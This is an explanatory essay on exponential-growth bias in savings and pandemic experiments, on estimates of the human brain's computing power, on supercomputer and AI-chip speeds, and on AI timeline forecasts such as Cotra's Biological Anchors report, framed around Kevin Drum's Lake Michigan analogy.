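The bias should lead people to save too little, because saving seems less rewarding than it is, and to borrow too much, because debts seem to grow more slowly than they do. Levy and Tasoff mention a British payday lender that advertised its loans at "1 percent per day". At that rate, a £100 debt grows to £3,778 in a year if it compounds daily, while a borrower who ignores compounding expects £465. The mistake is small if the borrower repays quickly. After thirty days the debt is £135, and the borrower expects £130.

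Household data fit these predictions. In American surveys from 1977 and 1983 that included a question about interest rates, Stango and Zinman found that households with a larger bias borrowed more and saved less. Levy and Tasoff had financial records for 296 of their participants. Among people with similar incomes, ages and education, a fully accurate person had 55% to 90% more assets than a fully biased one, depending on how Levy and Tasoff weighted the sample. They warn that this does not prove the bias causes people to save less, since having fewer assets may also cause the bias.

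Levy and Tasoff also describe a later study by Stango and Zinman that makes a causal link more plausible. When the American government required lenders to state an annual percentage rate and enforced the rule, the gap between the interest rates paid by the most and least biased borrowers narrowed. Before that, lenders had apparently been charging more to people who could not work out the rate themselves. The bias also affects expectations about pensions. In *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (2011), McKenzie and Liersch report an experiment in which most participants expected savings to grow in a straight line over forty years.

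People can get help with exponential growth if they know they misjudge it. Levy and Tasoff (2016), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Overconfidence*, tested whether people know. They gave 96 students at the Claremont Colleges in California 32 questions and offered up to $25 for accuracy. Students could also bid for the correct answer. Those working without help earned $11.33 on average, so having the correct answer would have added about $13.67, but the average bid was $5.70. By this measure, 86% of the students were overconfident, and the least accurate tended to be the most overconfident.

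The students were also willing to pay $4.59 on average for a spreadsheet that did not significantly improve their answers. *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (Cordes, Foltice and Langer, 2019) similarly found that the amount people would pay for help with the arithmetic had hardly any relation to how much it would help them.

People are better at suspecting the bias in others than at avoiding it themselves. In a Swiss experiment during the COVID-19 pandemic, 66% to 91% of students, depending on the group, thought that most other participants had underestimated the growth of a disease. In the groups that had to estimate numbers of cases, most students had underestimated it too.

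### Rates, doubling times and dates

Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, ran that experiment online on 25 and 26 March 2020, while schools and most shops in Switzerland were closed. Their 459 participants were university students in fields other than science, technology, engineering and mathematics. All read about a country with 974 cases of an infectious disease. Some were told that cases grew by 26% a day, and others that cases doubled every three days, which is the same growth rate. Schonger and Sele asked some students how many cases there would be after 30 days, and others how long it would take to reach a million. They told everyone to answer by intuition, without a calculator.

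Thirty days is ten doublings, about as many as Drum's lake still needed in 2010.

| Description of the growth | Students estimated | Correct answer | Median answer | Share who underestimated the growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% a day | cases after 30 days | 999,253 | 15,000 | 90% |
| doubles every 3 days | cases after 30 days | 997,376 | 256,000 | 67% |
| 26% a day | time to a million cases | 30 days | 30 days | 42% |
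| doubles every 3 days | time to a million cases | 30 days | 30 days | 21% |

The median student who saw the daily rate expected 1.5% of the true number of cases, as if cases had doubled about four times instead of ten. The median student who saw the doubling time expected a quarter of the true number, or eight doublings. In the two groups asked for a length of time instead, the general tendency to underestimate growth disappeared. Fewer than half of those students underestimated it, although many answers were still wrong.

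One likely reason is that people can find the time by counting how many times a thousand must double to reach a million. Errors also look smaller when measured in time, as with the size of Drum's lake. Being off by a factor of four here means being off by only six days.

Schonger and Sele also asked students about the benefit of hand-washing and social distancing that cut daily growth in cases from 26% to 9%. The measures would prevent about 986,000 cases in thirty days, but the median estimate was 8,600 among students given growth rates and 82,000 among those given doubling times. Students did better when asked how many days the measures would delay the millionth case. The right answer is about 50, and the median answers were 60 with growth rates and 50 with doubling times. Most students asked for the number of cases prevented gave a figure even lower than the difference between their own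 estimates for fast and slow growth. People therefore seem to find it particularly hard to judge how much a change in the doubling time matters.

Drum's story gives a doubling time and ends with a date, which is the wording the Swiss students handled best. Someone who hears only that computing power grows by about 60% a year will find it harder to judge how fast that adds up.

*Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021) suggests a rule of 72 for people who are given only a percentage. It works like Bartlett's rule of 70. By this rule, a quantity growing 9% a day doubles in eight days.

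### Warnings, steps and graphs

American participants made similar errors about real cases of COVID-19. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies run in the second half of March 2020. In the first, people estimated the total number of cases in the United States on each day from 17 to 21 March. Their average estimates formed almost a straight line, too high on the first three days and too low on the last two, and they underestimated the growth by 45.7%. Conservatives underestimated it more than liberals did.

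In the second study, some participants first read a three-sentence warning that many people wrongly imagine a steady increase, and that cases were doubling every three days. Their estimates curved upwards more than other participants' did, but still less than the actual growth. They were also more supportive of social distancing.

In the third study, all participants learned the current number of cases and that it doubled every three days, and then estimated the number fifteen days later. Some first made four intermediate estimates, three days apart. Their final estimates were 2.7 times as high as the other participants' (173% higher), and they too were more supportive of distancing. In each study, chance alone would produce a difference in support that large only about one time in fifty. Lammers and colleagues thought that earlier attempts to teach people about the bias had mostly failed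 because the subject was less urgent to them than a pandemic.

The benefit of showing intermediate steps is consistent with Levy and Tasoff's finding that most people can handle a single period of growth. Someone who works through one period at a time never has to guess the effect of compounding. Drum gives his readers similar help by describing the lake decade by decade, instead of asking them to imagine the result of 56 doublings all at once.

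Graphs only sometimes help people judge exponential growth. Levy and Tasoff gave 185 participants an adjustable graph of how $100 grows, from which they could almost read off the answers to the simplest questions. They did no better than the 384 without one, perhaps because anyone who wanted help was already using a calculator. The 6% who said they had used an online calculator had a median α of 0.96, although they may have been better at such questions to begin with.

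Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, asked 521 people to extend scatterplots with linear or exponential trends. People extended linear trends accurately and with little bias, but they underestimated exponential growth when the points were noisy. A logarithmic scale reduced the error, as one would expect, since it turns an exponential curve into a straight line.

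*Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021) describes a similar experiment in which 122 people each saw twenty graphs of an epidemic. They underestimated growth most on linear scales, especially when the epidemic was well advanced, but their predictions on logarithmic scales were nearly correct. A logarithmic chart is therefore the better choice for predicting when the lake will be full.

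### Mistake or sensible guess?

It is less clear what kind of mistake people are making. They may understand compounding but be unable to do the sums in their heads. Cordes and colleagues distinguish arithmetic problems, which a pocket calculator would solve, from conceptual ones, such as not understanding what exponential growth is. The students who gained nothing from a spreadsheet evidently had more than an arithmetic problem. A spreadsheet speeds up a calculation but does not help someone who cannot see how to set it up.

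People may instead be assuming a different kind of curve. Jones (1984), in *Perception of inflation*, argued that a polynomial, a sum of powers such as squares and cubes, describes people's extrapolations better than an exponential with too small a growth factor. A few data points can fit both. For example, a polynomial with powers up to the fourth passes exactly through 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and gives 4,353 for 1980, about a fifth of the exponential answer. Someone who follows that curve has made a different guess about the process, one that the five numbers don't rule out. But many participants in the early experiments gave estimates well below even 4,353.

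People may also expect growth to slow down, and outside the laboratory they are often right. Duckweed stops spreading once it covers the pond, and governments act against pollution and disease. The United States had recorded about 200,000 cases of COVID-19 by the end of March 2020. If cases had kept doubling every three days, the total would have reached 6.4 million fifteen days later, but in mid-April it was about 640,000. Participants who raised their forecasts in response to Lammers and colleagues' step-by-step instructions had applied the doubling rule better, but their forecasts were not necessarily more accurate.

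This objection does not apply to the savings questions, which specify a constant interest rate. A third of Levy and Tasoff's participants still ignored compounding. So the bias is real when people know the rule of growth and have to work out its consequences. When they see only a few past values, as in the pollution experiments, a low estimate could reflect the bias, a different guess about the curve, or a reasonable doubt that the growth will last.

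Experimenters also tend to choose unusually fast growth, such as an index that grows by 170% a year or a disease that grows by 26% a day, and this makes the errors look dramatic. Levy and Tasoff calculate that with 5% interest over twenty years, even a person who ignores compounding altogether underestimates the result by only 25%. But computing power that doubles every 18 months grows fast enough for the bias to matter a great deal over a few decades.

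Participants in these experiments answered questions about pollution, duckweed, savings and disease, so applying the results to AI is an inference. Schonger and Sele (2021) point out that people first have to recognise that a process is exponential, and that many fail to do so because they believe exponential growth is always fast. This first step is harder with AI than in the experiments. A bank states its interest rate, but machine ability has no obvious unit, so people cannot easily tell whether it is doubling. The bias could help explain why some forecasters underestimated AI, but it does not show whether someone who rejects Drum's date has misjudged the doubling or expects it to stop.

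## Had computers reached the power of a human brain by 2025?

Drum's rule fills the lake in July 2025 by arithmetic alone, but real computers reached 10 petaflops, his figure for the brain, at different times depending on the machine. The world's fastest computer passed that speed in November 2011, a year and a half before his article came out. In 2025 a single top-end AI chip could reach it only by using very low-precision numbers, and a computer that an ordinary household could afford could not reach it. Neuroscientists can't yet say whether 10 petaflops is the right figure for a brain.

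### How much computing does a brain do?

Brains don't do floating-point arithmetic, so their power can't be measured directly in petaflops. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) therefore asked how fast a computer would have to be to perform any mental task that a brain can, given the right software. Carlsmith, who trained as a philosopher and worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts. His summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), compares the problem to building a brick bridge across a river that already has a steel one. Studying the steel bridge might show a builder that 100,000 bricks are enough, but not that so many are needed, and there is no clear answer to how many bricks the steel bridge is "equivalent" to.

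Most estimates of the brain's computing power come from counting the electrical pulses, or spikes, that neurons send one another across junctions called synapses. Multiplying the number of synapses by the spikes that reach each one per second, and then by the operations needed to model the effect of one spike, gives a speed in operations per second. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil assumed 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second at every connection, which comes to 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, or 20 petaflops. He later used 10 petaflops, a figure that TechRadar attributed to "some pundits".

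Carlsmith assumed 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, which gives 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arriving at synapses each second. At 1 to 100 operations per spike, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15, or one petaflop, is enough to match the brain, and he puts the chance that more than 10^21 is needed below 10%. Kurzweil's firing rate is at least 200 times higher than Carlsmith's, but he allowed only one operation per signal, so his total falls within Carlsmith's range.

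The firing rate also explains a much higher recent estimate. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) puts the human brain at between 86 petaflops and 1.72 exaflops, where an exaflop is 1,000 petaflops. The calculation assumes that neurons fire at their maximum rate, 1,000 to 2,000 times a second, and perform 1,000 to 10,000 operations each time. With 86 billion neurons, that gives the paper's range. But real neurons are silent most of the time. At one spike per second, the same method would give 0.09 to 0.9 petaflops, so the paper's figure is closer to an upper limit on the brain's computation than to a measure of its usual rate.

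Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, based his estimate on the retina instead of counting spikes. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he chose the retina, the thin layer at the back of the eye that begins to process what we see, because computers could already do its job. Robot vision programs could detect edges and movement about as well as the retina with a billion calculations per second. The brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, so Moravec estimated that matching it would take 10^14 calculations per second, the "100 trillion instructions per second" in the subtitle of Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* (2008).

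Carlsmith points out that the retina does much more than detect edges, since it can also anticipate motion, signal that something expected is missing and adapt to different lighting. Neural networks that predict its output more fully seem to need 10^13 to 10^14 operations per second, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure. The scaling factor is also uncertain, because the brain is a thousand to a million times the retina depending on whether one compares volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Multiplying the neural networks' figure by this factor gives 10^16 to 10^20 operations per second for the whole brain. Carlsmith treats this as weak evidence, partly because nobody has shown that the networks need all the arithmetic they use.

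Carlsmith also tried the same approach with image recognition. The program EfficientNet-B2 uses about a billion operations to classify one picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching that speed takes about 10^10 operations per second. His middle estimate assumes that truly human accuracy would take a hundred times as much computation, and that the task uses between a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of the brain. That gives 10^15 to 10^16 operations per second for the whole brain. He calls these inputs "very made-up", but the result is close to the estimates from counting spikes.

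Simulating a brain's biology takes far more computing power than matching its abilities. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) cites estimates from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom that range from 10^15 to 10^30 operations per second, depending on how much of the cells' chemistry is simulated. Physics gives a rough upper limit on the brain's own computing power. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit takes a minimum amount of energy, and the brain's 20 watts are enough for about 7 × 10^21 erasures per second. An ordinary computer erases at least one bit per operation, so on 20 watts it could do no more than about 7 × 10^21 operations per second. Carlsmith does not treat this limit as strict for the brain, because the brain may not work by erasing bits.

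Later work has not narrowed the range. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's 10^15. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16, within a range of 10^15 to 10^17, and calls this figure "an interpretable reference unit, not a literal claim" that such a computer would reproduce a mind. Drum's 10 petaflops is therefore still reasonable, though nobody can test it. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Zanichelli and colleagues describe computer models that by 2025 could reproduce some of the worm's behaviours, but researchers don't know how much detail a faithful model of even this animal needs.

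### A lake of the wrong size

If the brain runs at 10 petaflops, or 10^16 calculations per second, Lake Michigan holds 17 times too many fluid ounces to represent it, a difference of four doublings. ConservativeHome said computers would reach 10^16 calculations per second by 2025, which is how most people would understand the story. But on the story's schedule, the water passes 10^16 fluid ounces in July 2019. Lake Erie, which holds about 1.6 × 10^16 fluid ounces, would have been a much better match.

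Drum narrowed the gap in a 2018 Mother Jones article, *Human Power Computers Are Not Too Far Over the Horizon*, which doesn't mention the lake. He estimated the brain's computing power at about 30 petaflops and called this "roughly the consensus estimate", although estimates by then differed by many orders of magnitude. In the analogy, the water passes the equivalent, 3 × 10^16 ounces, in January 2021.

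In the passage that The Daily Beast reprinted, Drum credited the computers of 2013 with a thousandth of the power of a human brain, which doesn't fit the schedule either. The lake in 2013 contained almost 6 × 10^14 ounces, or 6% of the brain's 10^16. Starting from a thousandth, computers would need ten more doublings to match the brain, which at 18 months each would take until 2028.

### The largest machines

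Since 1993, TOP500 has ranked the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year by how quickly they solve an enormous set of equations using 64-bit numbers, which are accurate to about sixteen digits. Fujitsu's K computer in Japan, which Sequoia displaced in 2012, was the first to pass 10 petaflops. Fischetti had already announced in *Computers versus Brains*, a column in the November 2011 *Scientific American*, that "the contraptions have won" and that K computed four times faster than a brain. K's previous record was about 8 petaflops, so he must have put the brain at about 2 petaflops.

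If Drum's claim was about the largest computer in the world, it came true long before 2025. The fastest machine in mid-2013 was China's Tianhe-2 (Naik, 2014), at 34 petaflops. Japan's Fugaku reached 416 petaflops in June 2020 and was the first to exceed the 170 or so that a full Lake Michigan represents. America's El Capitan led the list at the end of 2025 with 1,809 petaflops, according to TOP500's *November 2025* (2025). That is 181 times Drum's figure for a human brain and 11 times the figure for a full lake.

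The record has nonetheless grown more slowly than the lake since he wrote. TOP500's *June 2026* (2026) lists a new leader, LineShine in Shenzhen, China, at 2,198 petaflops, and Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reports the same figure for November. That is 65 times the June 2013 record, so the record doubled six times in thirteen years, or once every 26 months. Doubling every 18 months would have multiplied the record by about 400.

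Drum's 18-month doubling time was slightly too cautious for the period since the 1940s. Konrad Zuse's Z3, a programmable computer completed in Berlin in 1941, took about a second to add two numbers, so letting one ounce of water stand for one calculation per second was a good starting point. Between the Z3 and the supercomputer El Capitan, the top speed doubled about 61 times in 84 years, or once every 17 months. By 2013 the fastest machines were so far ahead of the lake that they stayed well ahead even though their growth then slowed.

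Some of the slowdown reflects companies now putting their chips in AI data centres. Only 27 of the 500 machines on the November 2026 list were new, the fewest ever, because these centres were taking so much of the new hardware (翁, 2026, *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*). Their owners seldom enter them in the ranking. For example, xAI opened its Colossus centre in Memphis in 2024 with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together are rated at about 100,000 petaflops. That figure is for 16-bit numbers, so it isn't directly comparable with El Capitan's.

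### One chip, and how it counts

A 16-bit number is accurate to about three digits, and a 4-bit format can represent at most sixteen values. Shorter numbers need less circuitry and memory, so a chip can process many more of them per second. LineShine reaches 7,920 petaflops, 3.6 times its official speed, on a test that lets it do much of the work in shorter formats. AI chips gain far more because their designers devote most of the circuits to short numbers. Neural networks tolerate the rounding well, but a simulation of the weather or a nuclear explosion may not.

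In 2020 Carlsmith gave the example of Nvidia's V100, a chip that cost about $10,000 and ran at about 0.1 petaflops with 16-bit numbers. The H100 of 2022 is rated at about one petaflop in the same format, which matches his best guess for the brain. Its successor, the B200, was the main AI chip of 2025. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had put the price of that generation at $30,000 to $40,000. The table compares the B200 with El Capitan and products people buy for their homes. El Capitan's speed was measured, while the others are manufacturers' ratings, which programs rarely reach.

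| Hardware | Date | Number format | Petaflops | Compared with 10 petaflops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | November 2025 | 64-bit | 1,809 | 181 times |
| Nvidia B200 chip | 2025 | 64-bit | 0.04 | 0.4% |
| Nvidia B200 chip | 2025 | 16-bit | 2.25 | 23% |
| Nvidia B200 chip | 2025 | 4-bit | 9 | 90% |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 graphics card, $1,999 | January 2025 | 64-bit | 0.0016 | 0.02% |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 graphics card, $1,999 | January 2025 | 32-bit | 0.105 | 1% |
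| Nvidia RTX 5090 graphics card, $1,999 | January 2025 | 4-bit | 1.7 | 17% |
| Laptop that just meets Microsoft's "Copilot+" standard | 2024 | 8-bit whole numbers | 0.04 | 0.4% |

With 4-bit numbers, one chip had nearly matched Drum's estimate for the brain. An improved version, the B300, passed that estimate of 10 petaflops later in 2025, with a rating of 15. With 16-bit numbers a chip was still two doublings short, and with 64-bit numbers it was much further behind.

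It isn't obvious which of these formats suits a brain. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* cites a 2015 study by Bartol and colleagues, which found that the synapses they measured in rats came in about 26 distinguishable sizes. Telling 26 sizes apart takes 4.7 bits, so a 4-bit number may record a connection's strength almost as precisely as the synapse does. Sixteen digits are surely more than a neuron needs. But engineers in 2025 used 4-bit numbers mostly to run AI models they had already trained, and did most of the training with longer numbers.

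Zanichelli and colleagues report that the peak speed of chips has roughly tripled every two years. At that rate it doubles about every 15 months, faster than Drum assumed. But the latest chips are also larger, use more power and cost more, so a chip's speed is a poor guide to how much computing power a given sum of money will buy.

### What an ordinary buyer could afford

Wood took Drum to mean that the average computer would match a brain by 2025, which did not happen. The laptop in the table would need another eight doublings, or twelve years at Drum's pace, and most computers in use in 2025 were slower. Even an expensive graphics card for video games was six times too slow with 4-bit numbers and nearly a hundred times too slow with 32-bit ones, the usual format for graphics.

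The price of computing fell more slowly than Drum expected, at least for numbers of a fixed length. In February 2013 Nvidia sold its fastest graphics card for home users, the GTX Titan, for $999. It did 4.5 trillion 32-bit operations per second. By January 2025 the RTX 5090 did 23 times as many for twice the price. Computation per dollar therefore rose about twelvefold, doubling every 40 months, or about every 36 months after allowing for inflation. Two cards are a small sample, but Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI also found a doubling time longer than 18 months. Their 2022 study of 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021 put it at about 30 months.

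If the new card is allowed to use 4-bit numbers, however, it does about 190 times as many operations per dollar as the Titan. That is one doubling every 19 months, almost exactly Drum's rate. Much of the apparent progress thus came from using less precise arithmetic. Engineers can't repeat that gain many times, because only four bits remain to cut.

Drum's 2018 post gives a more favourable figure. Using a Wikipedia table of the cheapest computing power available, he found that prices had fallen by a factor of about seven in four years, or by half every 17 months. He warned readers not to take the exercise too seriously, since it multiplied the price of a good chip by several hundred and left out the power supplies, cooling and wiring that a real machine needs. He guessed that in another decade or so a computer with the power of a brain would be affordable for almost any AI researcher, though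 not necessarily cheap enough to have on a desk.

That forecast was more accurate than the one about the average computer. In 2025, reaching 30 petaflops with 4-bit numbers took eighteen RTX 5090s, which cost about $36,000 at list price, an amount many research groups could afford. With 32-bit numbers, it took nearly 290 cards and more than half a million dollars. But researchers no longer had to buy the hardware. Cloud companies rented out H100s for roughly $2 to $4 an hour each, and thirty of them provided 30 petaflops with 16-bit numbers for roughly $60 to $120 an hour.

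Moravec's forecast came true by his own estimate of the brain's power, 10^14 operations per second. He predicted in 1998 that cheap machines would have the necessary hardware in the 2020s, and the RTX 5090 just passes that speed with 32-bit numbers. He was more accurate about the date than Drum because he set a target a hundred times lower. The same card reaches Carlsmith's best guess of 10^15 only with 4-bit numbers.

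### Memory

All these comparisons concern arithmetic, the part of the job that is easiest for computers. A brain also stores a great deal of information and moves it around quickly. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* estimates the brain's memory at about 10^15 bytes, or a million gigabytes. An RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, so matching that would take more than 30,000 cards, though six would match Drum's figure for its speed. According to Carlsmith, the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strength of every synapse when he simulated a brain, so his program regenerated the brain's anatomy at every step instead. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that memory and the connections between chips now limit simulations of mammal brains more than processing speed does.

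Even the largest supercomputers run much more slowly when they have to keep fetching data. TOP500 publishes a second ranking for this kind of work, in which LineShine reaches 22 petaflops, a hundredth of its official speed, and El Capitan reaches 17.4. Both figures lie between Drum's two estimates for the brain.

AI Impacts' *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* compared brains and computers by communication alone, using traversed edges per second, the speed at which a computer can follow links through a large network. Counting each spike that crosses a synapse as one link, the brain's score was roughly one to thirty times that of Sequoia, then the best computer on the test, which had beaten the brain on Drum's measure. Computing at the brain's level would have cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour. AI Impacts guessed that the price would fall tenfold every four years and reach $100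 an hour in seven to fourteen years, but called the guess "fairly wild".

Computers are also far behind in their use of energy. LineShine draws 42 megawatts, as much as two million brains.

### "Lake Michigan has filled up"

Early in 2026, Prashant Kotak reminded LessWrong readers of the old animation and wrote, "Well, 2025 has been and gone, and Lake Michigan has filled up." The lake in the story does fill by 2025, which could already be calculated in 2013. Among real computers, the largest machines reached the power of a human brain before 2025, the best single chips reached it around 2025 if 4-bit calculations count, and most desktop computers had not reached it. Kotak also misremembered the target as the number of neurons in a brain.

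Kotak then assumed the water would keep doubling every 18 months and concluded that machine intelligence would exceed humanity's by an order of magnitude within six years. Six years at that pace is four doublings, a factor of sixteen. If the supercomputer speed record keeps growing as it has since 2013, it will increase about sevenfold over six years. If the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles every 30 months, it will increase about fivefold. Either would be a large gain, but machines would become that much more intelligent only if intelligence rose in proportion to computing power.

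## Which errors move a forecast date the most?

Drum's lake is about 17 times too large to represent a brain, but that error moves his forecast date by only six years. He also uses a doubling time of 18 months. If the measure is computation per dollar and the true figure is about 30 months, his doubling time is too short by less than a factor of two, but the date moves by eight years.

### Two rules

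A quantity that starts at *A* and doubles every *T* years reaches a target *N* after

*t* = *T* × log2(*N*/*A*)

If the true target is *k* times as large, *N*/*A* is also *k* times as large, and its logarithm rises by log2(*k*). The date therefore moves by

*T* × log2(*k*)

however far away it was. Getting the current level wrong by the same factor shifts the date by the same amount, because only the ratio between the level and the target matters.

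An error in the doubling time affects every doubling still to come, so it shifts the forecast date in proportion to the time remaining. If the true doubling time is 10% longer than assumed, a ten-year forecast should be one year longer and a thirty-year forecast three years longer.

When Drum's article came out in 2013, the lake was about eight doublings from full. At Drum's pace of 18 months per doubling, it would fill in 12 years, in 2025. At 30 months per doubling, it would take 20 years and fill in 2033, eight years later. Making the lake ten times as large would add only five years at Drum's pace. It would have to be 40 times as large to cause the same eight-year delay.

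Errors in the growth rate matter most in a long-range forecast, but errors in the target matter more as it gets closer. On Drum's schedule, only two doublings remained by mid-2022. Slower doubling would then have added two years, while a tenfold error in the size of the lake would still have added five.

### How Biological Anchors arrives at a date

The most detailed forecast of this type is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), a draft report of more than 200 pages, often called Bio Anchors. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated when a developer could first afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

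Cotra's target was an amount of training compute, the total number of operations needed to train a model, rather than a speed like Drum's. A brain running at 10^15 operations per second performs about 10^24 in its first 32 years. Cotra thought AI would need far more, because people build things less efficiently than nature does and because models need many more examples than people to learn a skill.

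Her main method starts with the speed of the finished model. Cotra took 10^15 operations per second as her central estimate for the brain and multiplied it by ten to allow for the cruder designs of 2020. She then estimated training compute as

*F* × *H* × *D*

*F* is the number of operations the model performs to process as much experience as a person takes in during one second. *D* is the number of data points it needs, which grows with its number of parameters, or adjustable values. *H* is the horizon length, the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. Learning to write a grammatical sentence has a horizon of seconds, while learning a new profession might have one of months or years.

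Training takes 3 × 10^34 operations if *F* is 10^16, the horizon is 30,000 seconds (about eight hours) and there are 10^14 data points. That matches Cotra's middle estimate for medium-length horizons. She thought the horizon could plausibly be anything from one second to several years, and called it her biggest source of uncertainty.

The report combines six of these estimates, which it calls anchors. The table gives their medians, as summarised by Epoch AI, and the probability that Cotra assigned to each.

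| Anchor | What it assumes | Median training compute | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | AI learns about as efficiently as a growing child | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | a brain-sized network learns from seconds or minutes of experience at a time | 10^32 | 20% |
| Genome | the model has as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | as above for the network, with hours or days at a time | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
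| Long horizon | the same, with weeks to years at a time | 10^37 | 15% |
| Evolution | training repeats the computation of all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low.

Cotra next asked when such a training run would become affordable. She expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years, and spending on the largest run to double every two years after 2025 until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. For 2025 she assumed a run that cost $1 billion and performed 4 × 10^26 operations.

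She also expected better algorithms to halve the training compute needed for a given level of performance every two to three years. Forecasters often combine hardware and algorithms into a single number, effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If a new method needs only a third of the operations, a run of 10^26 operations counts as 3 × 10^26. Tom Davidson used this measure in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy that extended Cotra's model. He estimated that going from AI that could do 20% of cognitive work to AI that could do all of it would take 10,000 times as much effective compute.

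When several factors grow together, their doubling rates add up. Spending that doubles every two years contributes half a doubling a year, falling chip prices contribute 0.4, and algorithms contribute up to half. At these rates, effective compute doubles 1.4 times a year, or grows about 2.6-fold. The medium-horizon requirement is 26 doublings above Cotra's starting point for 2025, so effective compute reaches it after about 19 years, in 2044. Limits on spending and algorithmic gains delay that date somewhat, and the larger anchors push the overall forecast later still. According to Epoch AI, the full model gives a probability of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded her median to 2050.

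### Twelve orders of magnitude

Cotra's forecast of training compute was very accurate. She assumed 4 × 10^26 operations for the largest training run in 2025. xAI's Grok 4, released that July, took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train, according to Epoch AI, and no larger training run was known by mid-2026.

Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors report forecast much too little algorithmic progress. Scott Alexander revisited the report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), drawing on John Crox's 2025 review of Davidson's model, which used data from Epoch AI. In Alexander's comparison, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute, which combines training compute and algorithmic efficiency, to grow 3.6-fold a year. It grew 10.7-fold a year, with training compute growing 3.6-fold and algorithms becoming 3.0 times as efficient. Training compute alone happened to grow as fast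 as Cotra and Davidson had expected training compute and algorithms to grow together.

They expected algorithms to improve by 30% a year, but the actual figure was about 200%. On a logarithmic scale, this difference accounts for about three-quarters of the gap between 3.6 and 10.7. Much of the rest comes from longer training runs, which neither had included. Epoch AI finds that the time developers spend training a leading model has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020.

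The largest language model of 2020, GPT-3, took roughly 10^23 operations to train. A target of 10^35, close to Cotra's middle estimate, was therefore twelve orders of magnitude, or about 40 doublings, away. At 3.6-fold growth a year, effective compute doubles every six and a half months and reaches the target in 22 years. At 10.7-fold growth, it doubles every three and a half months and reaches the target in 12 years. A tenfold error in the target moves the date by only 1.8 years at the slower rate and one year at the faster rate.

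The choice of target still matters, because Cotra's uncertainty about it was so large. Her lifetime and evolution anchors are thirteen orders of magnitude apart, a gap that takes 23 years to cross at 3.6-fold growth a year and nearly 13 at 10.7-fold. With the weights she chose, the choice of anchors hardly affected her result, as Alexander argues, because the highest and lowest roughly cancel out and leave an average close to the medium horizon. But someone in 2020 who believed in the short horizon would have had a target 300 times lower and, at 3.6-fold growth, a date more than four years earlier.

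Crox's calculation also depends more on the target than Alexander's summary suggests. Alexander writes that Davidson's model predicts human-level AI in 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers. But Crox changed two inputs. Faster growth in effective compute moved the model's date for full automation from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also estimated that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which implied that full automation needed about 5,000 times less effective compute than Davidson had assumed. That change alone moved the date to 2032, and the two together moved it to late 2028. His average across several scenarios, some of which include a slowdown, was 2030. Getting the target wrong by a factor of a few thousand can therefore move the date more than a large error in the growth rate.

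### How fast do algorithms improve?

Cotra's figure for algorithms came mainly from a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They measured how much computation it took to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012. By 2019 the best program needed 44 times less, so the requirement had halved every 16 months. That is an improvement of 68% a year, twice Cotra's eventual estimate. She chose a lower rate because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow test like image recognition, but not for a transformative model that nobody has built. Alexander quotes her as saying that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

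Alexander attributes the error to algorithms improving faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already found most of the gains. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2020. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a different method, comparing training compute with the length of task that models can complete, and estimates a rate of about 3.5-fold a year.

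Some estimates are lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, argues that improvements to the learning algorithm itself have produced less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year, the same as Cotra's assumption. This excludes the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The essay attributes much of the remaining progress to better training data and to engineering for particular chips.

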